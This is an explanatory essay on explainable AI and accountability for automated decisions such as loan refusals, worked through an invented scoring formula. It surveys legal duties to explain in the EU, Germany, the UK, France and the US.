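# Explainable AI for accountability: what an explanation of an automated decision must convey

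## Accountability and what an explanation adds to it

Explainable AI is research on how to show people how an AI system arrived at an output. Engineers use its methods to find faults in their own systems. The methods also matter outside the laboratory, because companies and public bodies use AI systems to decide, or help decide, who gets a loan, which job applicants get an interview and whose benefits stop. People affected by such a decision may want to know how it was made and to hold the responsible organisation to the explanation it gives.

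In a dispute of this kind, the affected person is the one the decision is about. The deployer is the organisation, such as a bank, that uses the AI system to make or support the decision. Often the deployer did not build the system, so there is also a supplier, the company that built it or sells its scores.

### Accountability as a relation

In everyday use, "accountable" is little more than a compliment. Mark Bovens wrote in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions", and he proposed a narrower meaning that an observer can check. Under his definition, an actor has a duty to explain and justify their conduct to a forum, meaning someone in a position to ask about it. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens uses the word only when all of these parts are present.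 *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021) cites a survey by Maranke Wieringa which found that researchers who study algorithms typically follow this definition.

Bovens was writing about ministers and European commissioners, but the parts of accountability he described also apply to a refused loan. The bank is the actor, and the forum may be the applicant, an ombudsman, a financial regulator or a court. These forums will not all ask for the same thing, which Bovens called the problem of many eyes. For example, an applicant asks about one file, while a regulator may care little about that file and much more about ten thousand others.

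The definition excludes much of what passes for accountability. A company that publishes information when it suits the company has no obligation to anyone, and a report to the general public has no forum that must examine it. Bovens therefore treated transparency as only a precondition of accountability. Scholars disagreed about whether the forum must also be able to impose consequences. Some thought that reporting, justifying and debating were enough. Bovens argued that without possible sanctions the actor merely provides information and risks nothing. The definition uses the word "consequences" rather than "sanctions" because ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone, still obtain redress.

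Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, takes the same side on sanctions and illustrates it with Magna Carta. Under the charter of 1215, the barons elected twenty-five of their number. Four of these could take a complaint to the king and demand redress, backed by the armed force of the rest. Kun also adds a stage after the sanction, an update to the AI system, because the point of holding anyone to account is that they behave better afterwards. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, adds the standards by which the forum judges as a separate element of the relation. That seems correct, since a lender and a refused applicant can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether one missed payment should count so much.

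With software, it is often unclear who the actor is. Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, applied Bovens's definition to 43 real disputes and found that organisations used this uncertainty to their advantage. Workday, which supplies software for screening job applicants, argued in a discrimination suit that it only provided a tool and that the employers did the hiring. The court rejected the argument. Air Canada, facing a complaint about misleading answers from its chatbot, claimed that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions". A chatbot cannot justify a policy or pay compensation, so the actor in Bovens's sense has to be the deployer, the supplier or both.

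### From inputs to a score, and from a score to a decision

A loan officer who turns an applicant down can give reasons, though they may not be entirely honest. Whether there are reasons behind a computer's decision depends on the kind of software. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook on fairness and machine learning by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, distinguishes programs that apply rules people wrote in advance from models that learn their rules from data. A program of the first, older type might check whether a claimant meets the conditions in a benefits regulation, and the reasons for those conditions come from the people who made the policy.

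A trained model has no such history. Its developer collects past cases, each with the facts available at the time and what happened later, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan. A learning procedure then searches for the rule that best predicts the outcome from those facts. Some models learn to imitate past human decisions instead, such as teachers' grades on essays. Each input to the model is called a factor. The model uses the factors of a new case to compute a score, a number representing how likely the outcome is.

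An invented lender makes this concrete. It has fitted a model to its past loans, and it scores every applicant as follows, with income and account balance in thousands:

score = 300 + 4 × income + 10 × account balance − 60 × missed payments

Approval requires a score of 500. An applicant with an income of 40, a balance of 4 and one missed payment scores 300 + 160 + 40 − 60 = 440, so the lender refuses the loan. A reader can check this arithmetic by hand, but real models can have far more factors and combine them in ways that nobody could write on one line.

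The 500 is the threshold that turns a score into a decision, and it has a different origin from the weights. *Classification*, another chapter of the same textbook, shows that the best threshold depends on what mistakes cost. The lender can mistakenly lend to someone who defaults or refuse someone who would have repaid. If both mistakes cost the same, it should lend whenever repayment is more likely than not. Suppose instead that a default loses nine times what a repaid loan earns. With a probability p of repayment, the expected gain from lending is p − 9(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.9. The lender would then set its threshold at the score where nine in ten past borrowers repaid. A competitor with the same model but smaller losses from default could reasonably lend to the applicant who scored 440.

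In this procedure, no one at the lender gives a reason for the weights. One missed payment counts for as much as 15,000 of income, or 6,000 in the bank, because those weights best predicted repayment among earlier borrowers. According to Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, a traditional committee debates the criteria and how much each should count, while the builders of a predictive model mostly debate what to predict, and the weights follow from that.

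Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguish two problems that this can cause. A model may be inscrutable, meaning that people cannot follow how it works, or nonintuitive, meaning that they can follow it but still not see why anyone would decide that way. The lender's formula is entirely open to inspection, but an applicant could still find the way it weighs missed payments against income bizarre.

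*The fallacy of inscrutability* (Kroll, 2018) argued that algorithms are fundamentally understandable. Even if people cannot follow a model's calculations, deploying it instead of one they can interpret is itself a design decision, as the earlier article *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) pointed out. A forum can ask the deployer to account for that choice like any other.

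### What counts as an explanation

In *Accountability of AI Under the Law*, Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues (2017), a group of legal scholars, computer scientists and cognitive scientists, asked what people want when they demand an explanation of a decision. Their answer was a description, in terms a human can interpret, of how the decision-maker got from a particular set of inputs to a particular conclusion. An explanation in this sense accounts for how one specific outcome came about, and organisations can easily offer something else instead.

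They can offer a general description of the system, such as "We assess income, savings and payment history." This description is accurate, but it applies equally to applicants who got loans and those who did not, so it contains no information about the 440.

A justification is different again, because it concerns why the rules are as they are. Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, imagine a driver who wakes up paralysed after a wheel came off the car and finds a crash report. The report describes the forces on the wheel hub and the molecules of the bodywork. It may all be true, but it is useless to a driver who wants to know how the wheel could come off a month after Ford serviced the car. Their second case is an imaginary Facebook tool that lets users change their recorded gender, location or taste for cat photos and see how their News Feed changes. Users would learn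 which facts about them affect the feed, but not why Facebook chose to rank posts by engagement.

Gillis and Simons conclude that institutions should above all justify their design choices to regulators with real powers, and that the law should put less emphasis on explaining models to isolated individuals. Selbst and Barocas similarly hold that understanding why a model's rules are what they are requires looking at how people developed the model. This argument is persuasive about the rules but weaker about individual decisions. If the lender's file records a missed payment that never happened, even the best-justified formula will still yield 440. A regulator reviewing the formula would find nothing wrong with it, whereas an explanation of this particular decision would reveal the false entry.

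Publishing the program code is of limited help. As Kroll and colleagues point out, experts often struggle to predict what a program will do from reading its code, and with machine learning the code exposes only the learning method, not the rule learned from the data. The lender could publish all its training software without revealing the 4, the 10 or the −60. Even someone who has the rule may wonder whether the organisation applied it in their case, and releasing all the data needed to check could expose other people's finances. Public inspection can also miss flaws. *Transparency ≠ Accountability*, from the research institute Data & Society, gives the example of the "Heartbleed" flaw, which entered OpenSSL in 2011. Hundreds of thousands of web servers relied on this security software. Its code was public and skilled programmers worked with it regularly, yet nobody identified the flaw until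 2014.

### Three questions for an explanation

According to Doshi-Velez and colleagues, an explanation of a single decision should let an observer tell how far a given input influenced or determined the output. They turn this general principle into three questions and require an explanation to answer at least one of them.

1. What were the main factors in the decision?
2. Would changing a certain factor have changed the decision?
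3. Why did two similar-looking cases get different decisions, or two different-looking cases the same one?

People ask about the main factors in a decision when there is a view about what should or should not count. For example, a court deciding custody must consider the child's interests, and a prosecutor must not consider race. For the refused applicant, the factors are income, balance and missed payments, and only the missed payment lowered the score. Ranking these factors is difficult because income contributed the most points, but all of those points were in the applicant's favour.

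Asking whether changing a factor would have changed the decision is most useful when the decision-maker may properly know a fact but might use it in the wrong way. Doshi-Velez and colleagues mention race in college admissions. In the lending case, the question has an exact answer. With no missed payment, the applicant would have scored 500 and got the loan. A balance of 5 instead of 4 would have raised the score only to 450, and the loan would still have been refused.

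Comparing cases tests whether decisions are consistent. Suppose a second applicant has an income of 38, a balance of 5 and no missed payments. The score is 502 and the lender approves, although this applicant earns less than the first, whom it refused. The payment record explains the different outcome. A third applicant has twice the first one's income, an empty account and three missed payments. The formula gives this applicant the same score as the first, 300 + 320 + 0 − 180 = 440, despite their very different finances, and the lender refuses again.

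One can answer such questions without seeing inside the system, by running it again with one input altered and comparing the results. For this reason, Doshi-Velez and colleagues thought that explanations were usually feasible and need not reveal trade secrets. The obstacle they stress is record-keeping. A doctor can often reconstruct the grounds for a diagnosis when a patient sues, but an AI system stores information about its decisions only if somebody designed it to, and by the time a complaint arrives it may be too late.

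Doshi-Velez and colleagues also thought that explanations are burdensome enough that society should be selective in demanding them. A decision-maker owes an explanation when the decision affected someone else, knowing about an error would be of some use, and there is some reason to suspect an error. The last condition can be hard for affected people to meet, because a refused loan applicant, for example, may have no reason to suspect an error until the lender mentions a missed payment. Doshi-Velez and colleagues soften this condition by treating all three as matters of degree, so less evidence of an error is needed when the injury is serious and can clearly be redressed. Legislators set their own conditions for requiring an explanation.

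### Which parts of the relation an explanation supplies

In Bovens's scheme, an explanation belongs to the stage at which the actor informs the forum. It also improves the questioning and judgement that follow, because the forum needs something specific to question and judge. An applicant who knows only that they were refused can do little but protest. If they also know that one missed payment took off 60 points, and that they fell short by exactly 60 points, they can check old bank statements and dispute a specific entry.

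The lender has to justify separately why payment history counts at all and why the threshold is 500, because the explanation does not contain those reasons. It also contains no standard for judging them, and it will not reveal some kinds of misconduct. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that certain kinds of discrimination show up only in aggregate, so a forum needs statistics on many decisions, though statistics cannot establish who is to blame for a particular one.

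The remaining parts of accountability come from law, contracts or public pressure. They include the duty to answer, the right to ask a further question when the answer is evasive, and the power to reverse a decision or impose a penalty. *FunnelAudit* (2026), a paper on auditing recommender systems, describes accountability as "a relationship, not a property of an explanation alone".

A dispute in Idaho shows how much these powers matter. The state used a formula to set budgets under Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. When recipients challenged cuts to their support, the state claimed that the formula was a trade secret. The recipients then argued instead that the state had denied them any meaningful opportunity to contest the cuts, a procedural complaint that did not depend on knowing the formula. This argument succeeded, and in 2017 they secured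 a court-mandated replacement for the system. When Pi and colleagues wrote about the case, fourteen years after it began, Idaho had still not fully implemented the replacement.

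## Establishing who is owed an explanation and what the law requires it to say

Whether the lender must explain its decision to the applicant who scored 440, and what the explanation must contain, depends on where the applicant lives and how the lender reached the decision. American law entitles a refused borrower to reasons whether a loan officer or a computer made the decision. European law has mostly made the right depend on how much of the decision was automated, so an applicant there must meet several conditions before anyone owes them an explanation.

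The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, is the main European law on explaining automated decisions. Under the GDPR, the affected person is the "data subject", and the organisation that determines why and how to use personal data is the "controller". The controller can be a deployer or a supplier. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. Article 15(1)(h) lets them request "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions, as well as the decisions' significance and likely consequences. A controller normally has one month to reply.

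Article 15 refers to the decisions described in Article 22. The applicant therefore has to show that there was a decision, that it was based solely on automated processing, and that it had a legal effect or affected them about as seriously. Article 15 grants the information "at least in those cases", so the duty may be wider, but it is certain only in those cases.

### Was there a decision, and whose was it?

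When a lender refuses credit based on a score that a supplier calculated, it may be unclear which of them made the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts that ask it to, faced this question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. A lender had turned down a person identified as OQ after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. OQ asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it made no decision, since the lenders who bought its scores made their own.

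The judges rejected that argument. Under their test, as National Law Review reported it, a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused a loan to a consumer with a poor score. SCHUFA's reading would also have left a gap in the law, because the agency could have withheld an explanation on the grounds that it had not decided anything, and the lender could not have given one because it did not know how the score was calculated.

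The duties under Article 22 therefore fall on the credit agency as well as the lender, as the lawyer Ruth Boardman noted in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. This is sensible, but it can divide the explanation between two companies. Suppose the invented lender had bought its scores from a supplier and refused everybody below 500. The supplier could explain why the applicant scored 440, but only the lender, which chose the threshold, could explain why 440 was too low.

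"Draws strongly" is also a matter of degree. A lender that refuses everyone below a fixed score plainly meets the test, and one that treats the score as a minor item in a long file probably does not. Applicants usually cannot tell which kind of lender they have. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Clemens Pfitzer, 2026) reports that Germany's Federal Court of Justice eased this difficulty in October 2026 by accepting that a short time between score and refusal can be enough to prove that the lender drew strongly on the score.

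### How automatic was it, and how serious?

Article 22 covers a decision only if it is based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, token human involvement does not count, and the person reviewing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it. A loan refusal is still solely automated if an employee confirms every refusal the software proposes, but not if the employee phones the applicant, hears that the missed payment was a bank error and can approve the loan anyway.

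Adding a real reviewer improves the decision, but it may also free the lender from the clearest European duty to explain it, even if the reviewer relied almost entirely on the score of 440. The SCHUFA ruling closes part of this gap where a supplier produced the score, and newer laws close more of it by dropping the word "solely".

The effect on the person must also be serious. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention as examples, so the applicant with 440 points should easily meet this requirement. Decisions involving small sums can meet it too. The leading case on what an explanation must contain concerned a contract worth €10 a month, and the judges did not dwell on whether that was serious enough.

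Article 22 prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A controller relying on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The European Commission has proposed rewording the article as part of a wider package of digital legislation. The parts of that package that do not concern AI regulation are still going through the legislature, and the consultancy usd, in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, expects agreement in the first half of 2027.

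### A phone contract for ten euros a month

An Austrian mobile operator refused to sign or extend a contract with a customer, identified in court papers as CK, because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough for a payment of €10 a month. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to disclose meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that a trade secret meant it did not have to tell her anything more.

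Dun & Bradstreet had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that this did not let her understand how her score had come about. The judgment became final, but the company provided nothing more, and the City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the company had done enough. CK then sued to have the judgment enforced.

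The information she had received also seemed to be wrong. It included a score that showed very good credit standing, yet the assessment behind the refusal had classed her as unable to afford the phone contract. "Equal weighting" could not explain how both could be true of her.

The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what Dun & Bradstreet would have to disclose. The expert's minimum was:

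- the personal data about CK that went into each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value the company had assigned to her for each factor
- the exact intervals within which different data earned the same value

To let CK check all this, the expert also wanted a list of the scores the company produced with the same rule in the six months before hers and the six months after. The Vienna court agreed that no one could verify the company's account without this much information. It then asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required the company to disclose that much.

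The CJEU answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), more than five years after the judgment that CK was trying to enforce. The judges began with the word "meaningful", whose translations differ in meaning across the GDPR's official languages. The Dutch and Portuguese words are closer to "useful", the Romanian one means "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish ones emphasise importance. The English and German words can refer both to how intelligible information is and to how valuable it is. The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so neither accurate but unintelligible information nor a clear statement of something trivial is enough.

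The CJEU held that the main purpose of the information is to let people use their rights to express a view on an automated decision and to contest it, which they cannot do without understanding the reasons. Lawyers had disputed for years whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation, because neither Article 15 nor Article 22 uses the word. It appears in the preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding. Following the *Opinion of Advocate General Richard de la Tour* (2024), the court held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the mechanism works and its result.

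The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach the particular result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. A complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this requirement, because most people could not use either. The judges also ruled that a controller must give an explanation even when its model is hard to explain.

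The judgment suggests that a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. For the invented lender, it might read, "With no missed payments, you would have scored 500 and we would have approved the loan." The applicant could act on that immediately, but it does not reveal how the lender used income or savings, which a court might well want to know. In its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU summarised the duty as covering which data the controller used "and how they have been used". The quoted words are missing from the corresponding paragraph of the English judgment, though they fit the requirement to explain the procedure.

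The judges neither adopted nor rejected the expert's list. CK is entitled to part of it regardless, because the opening words of Article 15 separately give her a right to her own personal data so that she can check that they are correct. She is also entitled to an explanation of the difference between the favorable score and the assessment that led to the refusal. It is less clear whether she is entitled to the formula. Under the ruling, a complex formula is not a sufficient explanation, but the ruling does not forbid a court from ordering one alongside a plain account. The lender's formula has three terms and would fit in a letter next to the applicant's figures.

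The ruling does less to help people verify an explanation. The controller must describe what it "actually applied", so a plausible but inaccurate account of the model does not comply. But the judges did not give CK the year of comparison scores that the expert wanted her to have so she could check the account. Much of the checking is left to authorities and courts, which also assess trade secret claims.

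A controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must hand that information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and determines how much the affected person gets to see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR precludes such a rule. Secrecy can still limit an explanation, but the company no longer makes the final decision about what is secret. In practice, though, an applicant may have to file a complaint or sue before anyone else looks at the information, and has little reason to do so over a €10 contract.

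### New rights for borrowers

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 removes the most restrictive condition. Article 18(8) applies when the assessment of a consumer's creditworthiness "involves" automated processing, whether or not a person made the final decision. The consumer can then ask the creditor for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, which must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance and its effects on the decision. Under the same paragraph, the consumer can also state their point of view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision.

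The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states had to adopt by November 2025 and apply from 20 November 2026, according to a summary by the Austrian Parliament. For consumer loans within its scope, the right it provides is now the easier one to use. The applicant with 440 points need not prove that the loan officer simply followed the score, and can ask the lender instead of an agency they may never have heard of. The directive does not cover small firms seeking business loans, or people refused a flat or a job.

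Germany added a rule on scoring to the same legislation. § 37a of its Federal Data Protection Act (BDSG) took effect on 20 November 2026 and replaced § 31. Within a week, Germany's data protection authorities set out their reading of it in the Datenschutzkonferenz's *Anwendungsbereich des neuen § 37a BDSG bei Scoring-Sachverhalten* (2026). In the view of the authorities, § 37a creates only an exception to the Article 22 ban, not a general licence to score people. Anyone who computes a score, they say, still needs one of the GDPR's ordinary legal grounds for using personal data.

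§ 37a also limits what data may go into a score. According to Mittelstand Cafe's *Kreditscoring ab 20. November 2026* (2026), the excluded data include age, sex, name, address and account movements. The industry association Bitkom (2026) objected to the absolute ban on address data at the draft stage. The authorities want controllers to consider the lists of excluded data even where Article 22 does not apply, for example when weighing their own interest in scoring against the interests of the people scored.

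These limits make an explanation more useful. A German applicant who learns that their address lowered the score has found a possible breach of the law and does not need to show that the address was wrong. In Germany, the invented lender's lawyers would have to work out whether the applicant's account balance, which its formula uses, counts as information about account movements.

### The AI Act and its uncertain date

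Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI systems, applies to much more than credit decisions. It covers decisions that a deployer makes based on the output of a "high-risk" system listed in Annex III of the Act. The list includes systems for recruitment, education and creditworthiness assessment, as the law firm Cobalt notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI*. It also includes systems for critical infrastructure, but Article 86 exempts them.

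*Article 86*, on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives an affected person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, but it need not be fully automated. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, so the GDPR still governs a fully automated loan refusal.

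"Main elements of the decision" could mean a short list of factors or something fuller. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable consumers to challenge the decision effectively. BEUC is an advocate, but its reading matches the approach of the CJEU, which derived the content of an explanation under the GDPR from its use in contesting decisions.

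It is hard to say whether anyone can use Article 86 in December 2026. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. A month before that date, the European Parliament and Council adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed many of the rules on high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. But the postponement covers only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The amended timetable, which Holistic AI reproduces in *Article 113*, keeps 2 August 2026 as the general date. The law firm Steptoe also notes, in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, that obligations the amendments do not specifically address keep their original dates. On the plain wording, then, legislators did not postpone Article 86.

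A deployer has two decent counter-arguments. The first is that legislators postponed Section 1 of Chapter III, which contains the rules for classifying a system as high-risk, so there may be no high-risk systems for Article 86 to apply to until December 2027. An applicant could reply that the published Annex III already lists credit scoring. The second argument is harder to answer. Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems already on the market before the Chapter III date only if those systems later undergo significant design changes. Taken literally, this excludes most scoring and recruitment software in use today, and may continue to exclude it long after 2027 if nobody redesigns it. Deployers whose systems are intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

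The counter-arguments look strong enough that a person refused a loan or a job in December 2026 should not rely on Article 86 alone. The date in the general timetable is still reason enough for deployers to be ready to answer requests for an explanation.

### Britain and France

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the rules on automated decisions with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, in force since February 2026. These articles cover significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Most such decisions are now lawful as long as the controller provides the safeguards in Article 22C. The controller must give people information about the decisions made about them, and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

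The requirement to give "information about" a decision is vague, so a lender could argue that it has complied by telling the applicant that a computer refused the loan. A court might answer that nobody can contest a decision with so little information, as the CJEU reasoned in CK's case. British courts may consider that judgment, but it does not bind them. The separate right of access in Article 15 also remains in UK law.

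French public bodies have a much more exact duty. The French code on relations between the public and the administration covers individual decisions that an authority takes on the basis of an algorithm, including those in which officials also played a part. The authority must mention the algorithm in the decision. If the person asks, it must then state in intelligible form:

- how far and in what way the algorithm contributed to the decision
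- which data it processed and where they came from
- the parameters, and where appropriate their weights, as applied to this person's situation
- the operations that the algorithm carried out

France wrote this list into a decree in 2017, years before the Vienna court's expert arrived at something similar for CK. Item three goes further than any other rule described here. If the invented lender were a French public body, it would have to tell the applicant that a missed payment deducts 60 points and that the applicant had one. The duty excludes legally protected secrets and does not apply to private companies.

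### American notices of reasons

In the United States, refusing credit triggers a duty to explain. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a statute against discrimination in lending, and Regulation B, which implements it, a creditor must notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving the completed application. The creditor must either give the reasons then or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. This duty applies even when there is no reason to suspect an error, unlike the one in the scheme that Doshi-Velez and colleagues proposed.

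The creditor must give specific reasons, and they must be the principal ones. Under Regulation B, it is not enough to cite internal standards or policies, or to say that the applicant failed to achieve a qualifying score. A lender that said only "You scored 440 and we require 500" would therefore violate the regulation, even if the statement were true.

The official commentary on Regulation B has long addressed scoring systems. The reasons a creditor gives must describe factors it actually scored, and giving more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The creditor can choose the reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who barely passed, or with the average for all applicants, and reporting the factors on which the applicant fell furthest short. The two methods can produce different reasons for the same refusal, because people who barely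 passed may have quite different finances from applicants in general.

A creditor has to name the factors but need not explain how or why they counted against the applicant. The invented lender could comply by citing the missed payment, without mentioning the 60 points, the threshold or the fact that a clean record would have been enough. If a lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose the credit score it used and the key factors that lowered that score.

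The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied these rules to AI in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that a creditor cannot use its model's complexity as an excuse for not giving specific reasons. In 2023 it added that a creditor may not simply tick the nearest reason on the bureau's sample form if it was not the real reason. New leadership can withdraw guidance like this quickly, and the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in a single day in May 2025. Lenders must still state specific reasons even if the guidance is withdrawn, because the statute and the regulation both require it and neither has an exception for complicated models.

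Outside credit, Americans' right to an explanation depends mainly on state law. In 2024, Colorado's legislature passed a broad law covering employment, housing, insurance and other important decisions. It would have required deployers of AI systems to state the principal reasons for an adverse decision, how the system contributed and where the data came from. Legislators postponed the law before any deployer had to comply, so companies in Colorado need to check the text in force on the day of a decision.

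California's privacy regulator has issued rules on automated decision-making technology that businesses there must follow from 1 January 2027. The rules cover significant decisions in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. If a person subject to such a decision asks, the business must explain its purpose in using the technology, the logic involved and the outcome for that person. Personal information governed by federal financial privacy law is exempt, so the rules will probably matter more to job applicants than to borrowers.

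### The rules side by side

| Rule | Trigger | Who answers | What the answer covers | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Art. 15(1)(h) | Request after a solely automated decision with serious effects | Controller, sometimes the supplier | Procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | In force |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Art. 18(8) | Request; automated processing played a part in the credit assessment | Creditor | The assessment, the logic and risks of the processing, its effect on the decision | National rules apply since 20 November |
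| § 37a BDSG (Germany) | Scoring for solely automated decisions | Controller | Limits the data in a score; the GDPR right of access continues | In force since 20 November |
| AI Act, Art. 86 | Request; harmful decision based on an Annex III system | Deployer | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Not expressly postponed, but of doubtful use before December 2027 |
| UK GDPR, Art. 22C | Significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Controller | Information about the decision | In force |
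| French administrative code | Request; individual decision based on an algorithm | Public body | Contribution, data and sources, parameters and weights, operations | In force |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B (US) | Refusal of credit | Creditor | Specific principal reasons | In force |
| California regulations | Request; technology largely replaced human decision-making | Business | Purpose, logic and outcome | Compliance from 1 January 2027 |

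Borrowers do fairly well under these rules, and several of the rights can apply to the same refusal. Other people's rights can depend on how the decision happened to be made. If a German employer's software ranks 500 job applications and a recruiter reads only the top twenty, the person in 480th place can argue that no human considered them and that the GDPR therefore entitles them to an explanation. The person in fifteenth place, whom the recruiter rejected after a careful look at the file and the ranking, has a much weaker claim under the GDPR and would have to rely on Article 86, if it already applies.

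## Deciding what the explanation must contain

Under most of these laws, the deployer must work out what to write. A lender cannot tell from the phrases "meaningful information" and "main elements of the decision" whether to mention its threshold. In CK's case, the CJEU derived the content of an explanation from the affected person's need to contest the decision. The same method works for other recipients, who need explanations for other purposes.

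### What each recipient has to do

According to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), the people who build a system ask whether it works as intended and complies with equality law, while the people it affects ask "Am I being treated fairly?" and want to know what they could do differently next time.

Someone refused a loan by an automated system may want to spot an error, contest the decision or adapt to it. To spot an error, they need every fact the lender used, the value it recorded for each and the source of that value. For example, they can check "one missed payment in March 2025, reported by the credit agency" against a bank statement, but "payment history" is too vague to check. If the record is right and they still want to contest the decision, they need to know how much the missed payment counted and who has the power to change the result. To adapt, they need to know what would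 have been enough for approval.

To decide independently, the employee who reviews a case after a complaint needs the original documents and a list of what the model ignores. A reviewer who has only the formula and the three inputs will redo the sum and get 440 again. The formula has no factor for the reason a payment was missed, such as a computer failure at the applicant's bank that day.

Both of them need to know how certain the system was, which a score alone does not show. Suppose that 80% of past borrowers with scores of about 440 repaid, and the lender requires 90%. The lender then expects this applicant to repay, and refuses only because defaults are so costly. The 80% figure may also be imprecise. If it comes from 50 past borrowers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 69% and 91%, and the top of that range is above the lender's cut-off. With 5,000 borrowers, the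 range shrinks to between 79% and 81%. A reviewer therefore has much more reason to look beyond the score when the figure comes from only 50 borrowers.

An auditor, who may work for the lender, a regulator or an outside firm, tests many cases at once. Suppose 600 refused applicants each have one missed payment, all reported by the same credit agency and dated the same day. Each refusal looks ordinary on its own, and only someone who can sort the whole set by source and date will suspect a faulty data transfer. Auditors therefore need the same searchable fields for every case more than they need well-written letters.

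| Item | Affected person | Reviewer | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors, values and sources | Each fact used about them and its origin | The same, with the original documents | The same fields for every case |
| Path to the decision | Score, threshold, and whether a person took part | Also what the model leaves out | Model version and threshold on each date |
| What would have changed it | Corrections or changes that would have been enough | Distance from the threshold | Effect of changing one factor across many cases |
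| Certainty | How people with similar scores turned out | Number of similar past cases, and any sign that this one is unusual | Error rates, overall and by group |
| Responsibility | A team to contact | Who supplied the data and who set the threshold | Who approved each version |
| Next step | Deadline, useful evidence, outside complaint | Power to correct the record and reverse the decision | A way to get faulty cases reopened |

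### Two official lists

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, wrote guidance on explaining AI decisions with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The part of it that deals with content, the ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, distinguishes six types of explanation:

- rationale: the reasons for the decision, in plain language
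- responsibility: who develops and manages the system, and whom to contact for a human review
- data: which data went into the decision, and how the organisation used them
- fairness: what the organisation did to prevent bias, and whether it treated this person equitably
- safety and performance: how accurate, reliable, secure and robust the system is
- impact: what the system and its decisions may do to the person and to society

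Each type of explanation has a process side, about how the organisation designed and ran the system, and an outcome side, about the particular decision. In a data explanation, the invented lender would describe how it collected and checked its records of past loans, which is process, and list this applicant's income, balance and missed payment, which are outcome. A responsibility explanation is almost all process, although the ICO also wants people to learn how long a review will take and what the reviewer will consider. The ICO does not expect every recipient to get all six types.

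The American list comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that specialises in measurement. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) ask first that a system supply evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes, a principle they call "explanation". This principle sets no standard of quality, so a false or unintelligible reason would satisfy it. The other three principles add standards, among them "meaningful", which requires that the intended recipient understand the explanation, and "explanation accuracy", which requires that the explanation correctly reflect how the system produced its output.

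An explanation can be accurate even when the decision is wrong. A lender that relied on a missed payment that never happened could still accurately explain how it reached its decision.

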